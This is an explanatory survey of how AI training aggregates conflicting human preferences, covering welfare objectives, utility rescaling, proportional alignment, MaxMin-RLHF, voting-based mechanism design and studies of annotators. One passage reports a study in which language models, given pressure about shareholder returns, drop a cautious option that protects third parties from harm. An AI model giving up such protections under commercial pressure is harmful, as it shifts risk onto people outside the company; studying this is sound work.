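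Suppose a system answers two requests. Saying yes to the first instead of no raises Ann's welfare by 8 and lowers Ben's by 2. Saying yes to the second raises Ann's welfare by 6 and lowers Ben's by 4. We can measure each person's welfare relative to a system that decides at random, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do.

| Objective | First request | Second request | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Yes | Yes | 7 | −3 |
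| Largest total that leaves nobody worse off than random decisions | Yes | Yes, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0 |
| Best result for whoever gains least | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Best result for Ben | No | No | −7 | 3 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal, so the Pareto criterion gives no reason to choose one over another. Maximizing a weighted sum, the form Harsanyi derived, selects the policy in the first row if Ben's weight is less than 1.5 times Ann's, the third if it is between 1.5 and 4 times hers, and the last if it is higher. The second and third objectives also depend on using random decisions as the baseline.

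Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider systems whose users might lie about their preferences. One rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is to pick a user at random and do what that user wants. In this example, this rule leads to the first row half the time and the last row otherwise, so Ann and Ben each have an expected welfare of 0. Both would expect to do better under the policy in the third row.

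### Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale

Most of these objectives require a common scale for people's utilities. One candidate is Peitler and Schlag's scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Another divides each person's utilities by their total, so that they add up to 1. The choice of scale can change which option wins.

| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's original numbers | 100 | 80 | 0 |
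| Ben's original numbers | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Sum of the original numbers | **100** | 83 | 10 |
| Sum when each person's scale runs from 0 to 1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 |
| Sum when each person's utilities add up to 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | **0.77** |

Both kinds of rescaling remove a difference that matters if Ann really has ten times as much at stake, but they correct a mistake if Ben merely uses smaller numbers. Making the utilities add up to 1 also favours people who like only a few options. Ann likes a and b almost equally, so her support is divided between them, while most of Ben's goes to c.

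Gölz and colleagues assume only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. They point out that this is weaker than either kind of rescaling, because someone with little at stake can have utilities close to zero for every outcome. But the assumption still limits how much any one person can count. If Ben would suffer a thousand times more than anyone else could, his loss is still at most 1, so the scale can reflect the difference only if everyone else's utilities are shrunk to fit. Without such a limit, distortion would be infinite, because one person's unobserved utility could outweigh everyone else's.

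In the 2024 paper *Policy Aggregation*, Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia suggest a way to avoid rescaling. They describe each policy by how often the system takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a geometric shape. They measure how good a policy is for someone by the share of the shape, by volume, made up of policies that person likes less. This lets them apply voting rules such as the Borda count even though there are infinitely many policies.

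In the 100-unit example, Ann prefers (50, 50) to about half of the full divisions and (1, 99) to about 1 per cent of them. Multiplying her utilities by ten does not change these percentages. All the full divisions tie if we add Ann's and Ben's percentages, as they do under the Borda count. Choosing the division with the highest minimum percentage gives (50, 50).

Counting the policies between two options violates independence. The method also depends on how the possible actions are described, because adding an action that does almost the same thing as an existing one can change everyone's percentages, much as the paraphrase changed the Borda count. A person who finds all policies nearly equal still gets percentages from 0 to 100.

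### Giving each view its share

Some researchers want a system's outputs to reflect the full range of people's views. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51 per cent of people prefer x to y, RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning both always produce x. If two people in a hundred change their minds, both methods always produce y. *Population-proportional alignment* requires the probability of each response to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best.

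The obvious way to achieve this is to pick a person at random and produce their favourite response, but pooled comparisons don't always show which responses people like best. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses in the order x, c, y and the other half in the order y, c, x. Every comparison then splits evenly. The same would happen if the two orders were c, x, y and y, x, c. Yet c is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the annotators in the second.

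Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits. The share of people who like a response best can't exceed the share who prefer it to any particular alternative. For each response, their method takes the smallest of these pairwise shares as the limit and makes the response's probability proportional to it. In the case just described, each response has a limit of 50 per cent and a probability of one-third.

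In the 60/40 example, the method produces x 60 per cent of the time and y 40 per cent. Adding the paraphrase z makes no difference, because nobody prefers z to y, so z's limit is zero. The method satisfies the Pareto criterion and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But no method can both give every group a fixed fraction of its share and always choose a response that beats every other by a majority. Kim and colleagues add a setting that lets developers move between these two goals.

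The test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The *win rate* is how often people preferred a method's choice to a film picked at random. The *proportionality* score is the lowest ratio, across the films, of a method's probability of choosing a film to the share of people who like that film best.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.77 | 0 |
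| Proportional method | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, set to favour majorities as much as possible | 0.78 | 0 |

A small language model was also trained in two styles on a standard set of instructions. The proportional version scored 0.50 for proportionality, compared with 0.38 for a common alternative to RLHF, and their win rates were nearly equal (0.84 and 0.85). Another language model supplied the preferences and classified the responses, so these results are weak evidence about real users.

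Proportional alignment gives minorities more influence than majority rule does, but it does not account for how much each person has at stake. If 60 people slightly prefer x and x ruins the other 40, the method still produces x 60 per cent of the time. It also counts only people's first choices, so it never produces a compromise that everyone ranks second.

### Offering several policies

Instead of choosing an objective in advance, a developer could prepare several policies for someone else to choose from. Cheol Woo Kim and colleagues studied this in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, a 2025 paper on systems that affect several groups. They consider a family of welfare functions called *p-means*. If n people have utilities u₁ to uₙ, the p-mean is

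((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low utilities count for more. When p is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest utility.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | **8.5** | 4 | 1 |
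| B | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | **6** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

Kim and his colleagues look for a small set of policies in which at least one scores close to the best possible for any value of p a decision-maker prefers. In this example, B alone achieves at least 76 per cent of the best score for every p of 1 or less. Offering both A and B raises that minimum to 80 per cent.

A small set like this shows decision-makers their options, which may help people unfamiliar with p-means. But a policy with a good score can still give people very different utilities from the best-scoring policy. Judged by average utility, B gets 76 per cent of the best score, but choosing it lowers Ann's utility from 16 to 9 and raises Ben's from 1 to 4.

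The set also depends on the scale of each person's utilities. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, C has the highest average and A has the highest minimum, the reverse of the earlier result. Only the geometric mean still favours the same policy. A decision-maker who picks a value of p without asking how the developer measured utility may therefore get the opposite of what they wanted.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that training a system for one weighting of its goals improves its results for that weighting but can leave it with fewer useful outputs for others. If nobody yet knows which weighting users or regulators will want, it may be better to choose one later.

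### Should developers choose a distributional rule?

The main argument for choosing a rule openly is that training on pooled preferences already applies one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says standard reward learning can act like "a hidden social welfare function". Developers adopt something close to the Borda count even if they say they have taken no position on whose interests matter more, and the results depend on which responses they happened to sample. If they state a rule, such as a limit on how much any group may lose, other people can check whether the system follows it and argue for a different one.

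But a choice made openly can still be unfair. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) object that a small number of people make most of the important decisions about AI systems. They argue that the people affected should help decide what a system aims for and how much weight each group's preferences receive. This makes the choice more legitimate, though voting on the rule also requires a voting rule.

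When each output affects only the person who asked for it, personalization avoids the problem. If the 60 annotators get x and the 40 get y, everyone gets what they prefer, and no single policy can do better. Developers may not have enough data to learn each user's preferences separately, but they can train a few reward models and match users to them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that when each user gives little feedback, a small set of representative rewards can serve users better than a separate reward for each user, on average, for the worst-served users and by the Nash product.

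Even then, there are reasons to limit personalization. Halpern and colleagues mention that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs. Personalization also cannot settle conflicts over a shared outcome. If Ann's assistant asks for (100, 0) and Ben's asks for (0, 100), someone still has to decide how to divide the units.

Another approach is to train systems on agreed norms instead of preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people concerned have negotiated. For example, a doctor does not decide whom to treat first by pooling the preferences of everyone in the waiting room, and perhaps an AI system in a hospital shouldn't either.

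Whether disagreement among annotators calls for a fair compromise also depends on why developers consult them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), annotators may apply the designers' own standards, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise their own authority over what the system should do. If 40 of 100 annotators misread the designers' instructions, the designers owe them no share of the output, but the 40 have a much stronger claim if the annotators represent the public on a matter that the public should decide.

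Using norms still requires a way to handle conflicts between them, as Halpern and colleagues point out about the written principles that some developers use to train their models. A norm for dividing things, such as "share equally unless someone is ill", is itself a distributional rule.

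## Experiments on AI systems that divide benefits between groups

Some researchers have built a distributional rule into an AI system's training and measured who gains. Others have tested systems whose developers stated no such rule to see whose interests the answers favour.

### Training for the group with the lowest reward

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) replaced RLHF's single reward model with a separate one for each group of annotators. They trained a language model to raise the average reward of whichever group had the lowest.

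Developers often don't know which annotators belong together, so the method infers the groups from their choices. It starts with a chosen number of rough reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their answers. It then refits each reward model to its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During the final training, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

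Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a group. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the annotators, and rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive. Other things being equal, it is 80 per cent higher for a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators than for one that makes up half.

Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20 per cent preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short.

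These two groups hardly disagree, because the majority was almost indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment. A short positive review is therefore better than a long positive one by the strong Pareto criterion. The experiment shows that pooled training can miss an improvement that makes neither group worse off, but it doesn't test cases where one group has to lose.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following written descriptions of what each group liked. For the first pair, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, its accuracy was 67 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other. When one group was twice as large, accuracy was 73 per cent for the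 majority and 49 per cent for the minority. At ten to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained language models and had GPT-4 judge their answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B, using each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was larger in the unequal versions.

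| Training method | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 57.8, 44.0 | 55.6, 51.7 | 55.6, 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 54.8, 48.0 | 52.1, 49.4 | 58.1, 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

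At a ratio of ten to one, ordinary RLHF produced models that GPT-4 judged worse for every minority than the original model. MaxMin-RLHF did much better, but its reward models were trained on groups of equal size. The fairest comparison is therefore with the second row, which MaxMin-RLHF beats by 1 to 3 points in five of the six cases and by 8 points in the other. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

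Under MaxMin-RLHF, as under leximin, a small gain for the worst-off group can outweigh a large loss for everyone else. No group lost much under MaxMin-RLHF in these tests, so they provide little evidence about this drawback.

### Which group is worst off?

To maximize the lowest reward, a developer has to compare reward levels between groups, but annotators' choices do not provide this information. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of a group's rewards does not change the choices the model predicts.

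| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Response y | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Response x, after adding 2 to Group 2's rewards | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Response y, after adding 2 to Group 2's rewards | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The rule favours y under the first set of rewards and x under the second, although both sets fit the annotators' choices equally well. Leximin has the same problem when only differences in utility are comparable. A developer could set each group's average reward for the original model's outputs to zero and measure gains from there. But this would treat the groups as if they started equally well off, even if the original model already served one of them much better.

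*MPO* (2025) proposes mixing preferences in a step after training, as an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, which it says has practical limitations. It also describes MaxMin-RLHF as prioritizing the worst-performing "reward dimension", but a dimension need not be a group of people. If one reward measures helpfulness and another brevity, raising the lower score makes the output more balanced but may not help the users who are worst off. The population-proportional method from 2025, described earlier, makes a larger change by giving each group some share of the outputs, without anyone having to identify who is worst off.

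### A redistribution rule that players voted for

A developer can let the people affected vote on a distributional rule instead of choosing one for them. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to design a rule that would win votes in an investment game.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One gets ten coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between two and ten depending on the version of the game. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

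The researchers compared three standard rules. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the coins they put in, and a liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their coins they put in. If the rich player contributes five of ten coins and the three poorer players each contribute both of theirs, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

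| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

If players care only about their own coins, any two of these divisions form a conflict pair, so the Pareto extension rule treats all three as equally good. A majority vote would choose the liberal egalitarian division by three to one.

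Over ten rounds, however, the rule also affects the size of the fund. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, contributions fell under the strict egalitarian rule because players could receive a share without contributing. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not. The majority can therefore end up with fewer coins under a rule that gives them a larger share of the fund.

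To find a popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played. A second system then tried out rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won the most votes. Each simulated player divided its own payouts under each of two rules by the number of coins it received each round, and was more likely to vote for the rule with the higher result.

Dividing by a player's starting coins is a way of comparing people, because one extra coin then counts five times as much for a player who starts with two coins as for one who starts with ten. Koster and colleagues chose this measure because it best predicted how people had voted in pilot studies, so it reflects voting behaviour rather than measured welfare.

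The learned rule paid players largely according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival rule, without knowing who had designed either, and voted for the one they preferred.

| Rival rule | Share voting for the learned rule | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 776 |
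| Libertarian | 61% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% | 1,744 |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57% | 736 |
| Decisions by human referees | 62% | 244 |

The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest to beat. When all four players started with ten coins, 65 per cent preferred the learned rule to it. In the most unequal versions only 47 per cent did, and the difference between the two rules was not statistically reliable.

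The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. Compared with the learned rule, they were less willing to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players less for contributing most of what they had.

The rich player's ability to stop contributing gave them some protection, as the rule trained on self-interested players shows. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid almost everything to the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, so restraint was in the majority's interest. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection, and Koster and colleagues warn that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, but someone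 would have to decide how much protection to add.

Majority voting also ignores the size of a loss, so the result would be the same whether an outvoted player lost one coin or all of them. In this experiment, the simulated votes were slightly more informative, because a larger difference in payouts made a vote more certain, but no player could count for more than one vote.

Majority preferences over divisions can also cycle, as they do when three people share 100 units. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a preprint, reports no cycles in a simulated tournament between simple rules that blend the three standard ones. This may be because the rules must treat players with the same coins and contributions alike, so two of the poorer players can't vote to take the third's share.

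After voting, each group played a few more rounds under a rule chosen by lottery, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes. A rule with three votes out of four had a 75 per cent chance. The lottery gave players no reason to vote insincerely, and it left the minority some chance of getting the rule it wanted.

### Training for the total

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) changed the objective from votes to the total amount that players keep. In their game, a planner gives four players resources from a common pool. Players keep as much as they like and return the rest to the pool. What they return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed a fixed size. If the pool runs out, the game ends.

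The researchers tested the trained planner and three simple rules on 160 groups, 40 for each. The pool usually collapsed when everyone received equal amounts. Giving players amounts in proportion to what they had last returned kept 60 per cent of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned little received little in the next round, and could then return even less.

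The trained planner produced a total about 150 per cent higher than the proportional rule's. It also produced less inequality, with a Gini coefficient (0 means complete equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. It excluded players who returned too little but usually let them back in soon, and it became less generous when the pool was low.

The planner treated players more equally because the pool lasted longer when more of them stayed in the game, although nobody had trained it to value equality. With a fixed amount to divide, maximizing the total would have given it no reason to do so. The researchers also built a simpler rule that imitated the planner and was easier to explain, and players liked that rule better.

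Both experiments used real people with money at stake, which makes them better evidence about conflicting interests than tests with simulated annotators. But the players were strangers in an online game, and in the investment game the researchers chose the rich player at random. People may judge redistribution differently when they believe someone earned a larger share.

### How language models rank stakeholders

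Developers of general-purpose language models rarely state a distributional rule, so researchers have to infer one from the models' answers. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave a model eight business decisions, including how to cut costs, where to relocate a facility and how to set dividends. For each one, the model had to rank five stakeholders: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability.

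In the cost-cutting prompt, for example, shareholders ask for aggressive cuts, employees ask the firm to avoid layoffs, and customers want the same quality of service. The prompt does not specify how much any group would gain or lose.

Park compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions and behave as Meta wanted. Each version answered every prompt 50 times, which gave 400 rankings per version.

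| | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Further training changed whose interests came first. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, or whether the developer intended the change. The base version sometimes gave unusable answers, so Park kept sampling until there were 50 valid ones for each prompt.

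Park also asks whether the further training made the model more balanced. He gives five points to the stakeholder in first place, four to the one in second and so on, and measures how far the average shares of points are from equal. The distance was 0.316 for the base version and 0.300 for the instruct version, so he concludes that training changed the direction of the bias without removing it.

This measure is hard to interpret. Any single ranking of five stakeholders has a distance of 0.4, because the points always run from five to one. The average can be closer to equal only if the model changes its ranking when asked again. A model would therefore look perfectly balanced if it ranked stakeholders at random, and as biased as possible if it always gave the same carefully considered ranking.

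A ranking also shows who comes first but not how much anyone gets. To test whether a model favours equality, the worst-off or the largest total, a researcher has to state amounts, as Engelmann and Strobel did with people. Suppose a model must choose between giving two groups (50, 50), (90, 55) or (140, 40). The first option is the most equal, the second is best for the worse-off group, and the third has the largest total. By changing the amounts, the researcher could also measure how large a loss to one group the model would accept.

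In another study, Park tested whether a model would change its recommendation under pressure. Each of 20 scenarios offered a cautious option, such as halting food production to trace contamination that was below the legal limit, and one that favoured the company's other objectives. Park then added a message about shareholder returns, a financial crisis or competition, and again sampled 50 answers for each version. The table shows how often the added message turned a majority for the cautious option into a minority.

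| Model | All scenarios | Harm to third parties | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20 of 30 | – | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 5 of 57 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The totals differ because Park counted only scenarios where the model had favoured the cautious option before the message. GPT-5 mini usually dropped that option when the people at risk were outside the company, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. Two companies asking the same question could therefore get different advice about whether outsiders should bear a risk, depending on which model they bought.

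Each of the last two columns covers only three scenarios, and all the prompts were short and invented. These scenarios are enough to show that the models have different tendencies, but not how a model would treat a real employee and a real customer who each asked it for help and gave it details that the prompts leave out.

### Unstable judgements

The methods in this section that learn from annotators' answers assume that those answers reflect stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this assumption on two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had rated very similar items on a scale up to 100. The paired ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

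Some of the differences were extreme. One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor that meant the same thing.

Pooled training treats inconsistent answers as a sign of weak preference, which is reasonable if people are nearly indifferent. But annotators may also answer inconsistently because they are distracted or have never thought about the question. MaxMin-RLHF can also put these annotators in the wrong group, because it uses their answers to decide which group they belong to.

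In PluriHarms, the errors did not seem to cancel out across annotators, because the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. In 18.6 per cent of cases, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

The new verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look very consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. If so, removing inconsistent annotators reduces the influence of people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

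### Who the annotators are

Annotators may also accept several answers, which a forced choice between two responses would hide. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on topics where their backgrounds might matter. For each prompt, three annotators marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three annotators.

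Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural perspectives. Some of their examples support this, such as the question of when Malaysia became independent. A person might reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Someone who accepts two responses may also lose little when a system produces only one of them.

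The choice of annotators matters more when people disagree about who should benefit. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether the state should keep special privileges for Malays and indigenous groups or treat everyone equally. Nationally, 49 per cent supported the privileges and 48 per cent supported equal treatment. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A developer who recruited annotators mainly from one of these groups would find a clear majority for one distributional rule, even though young Malaysians as a whole are almost evenly split.
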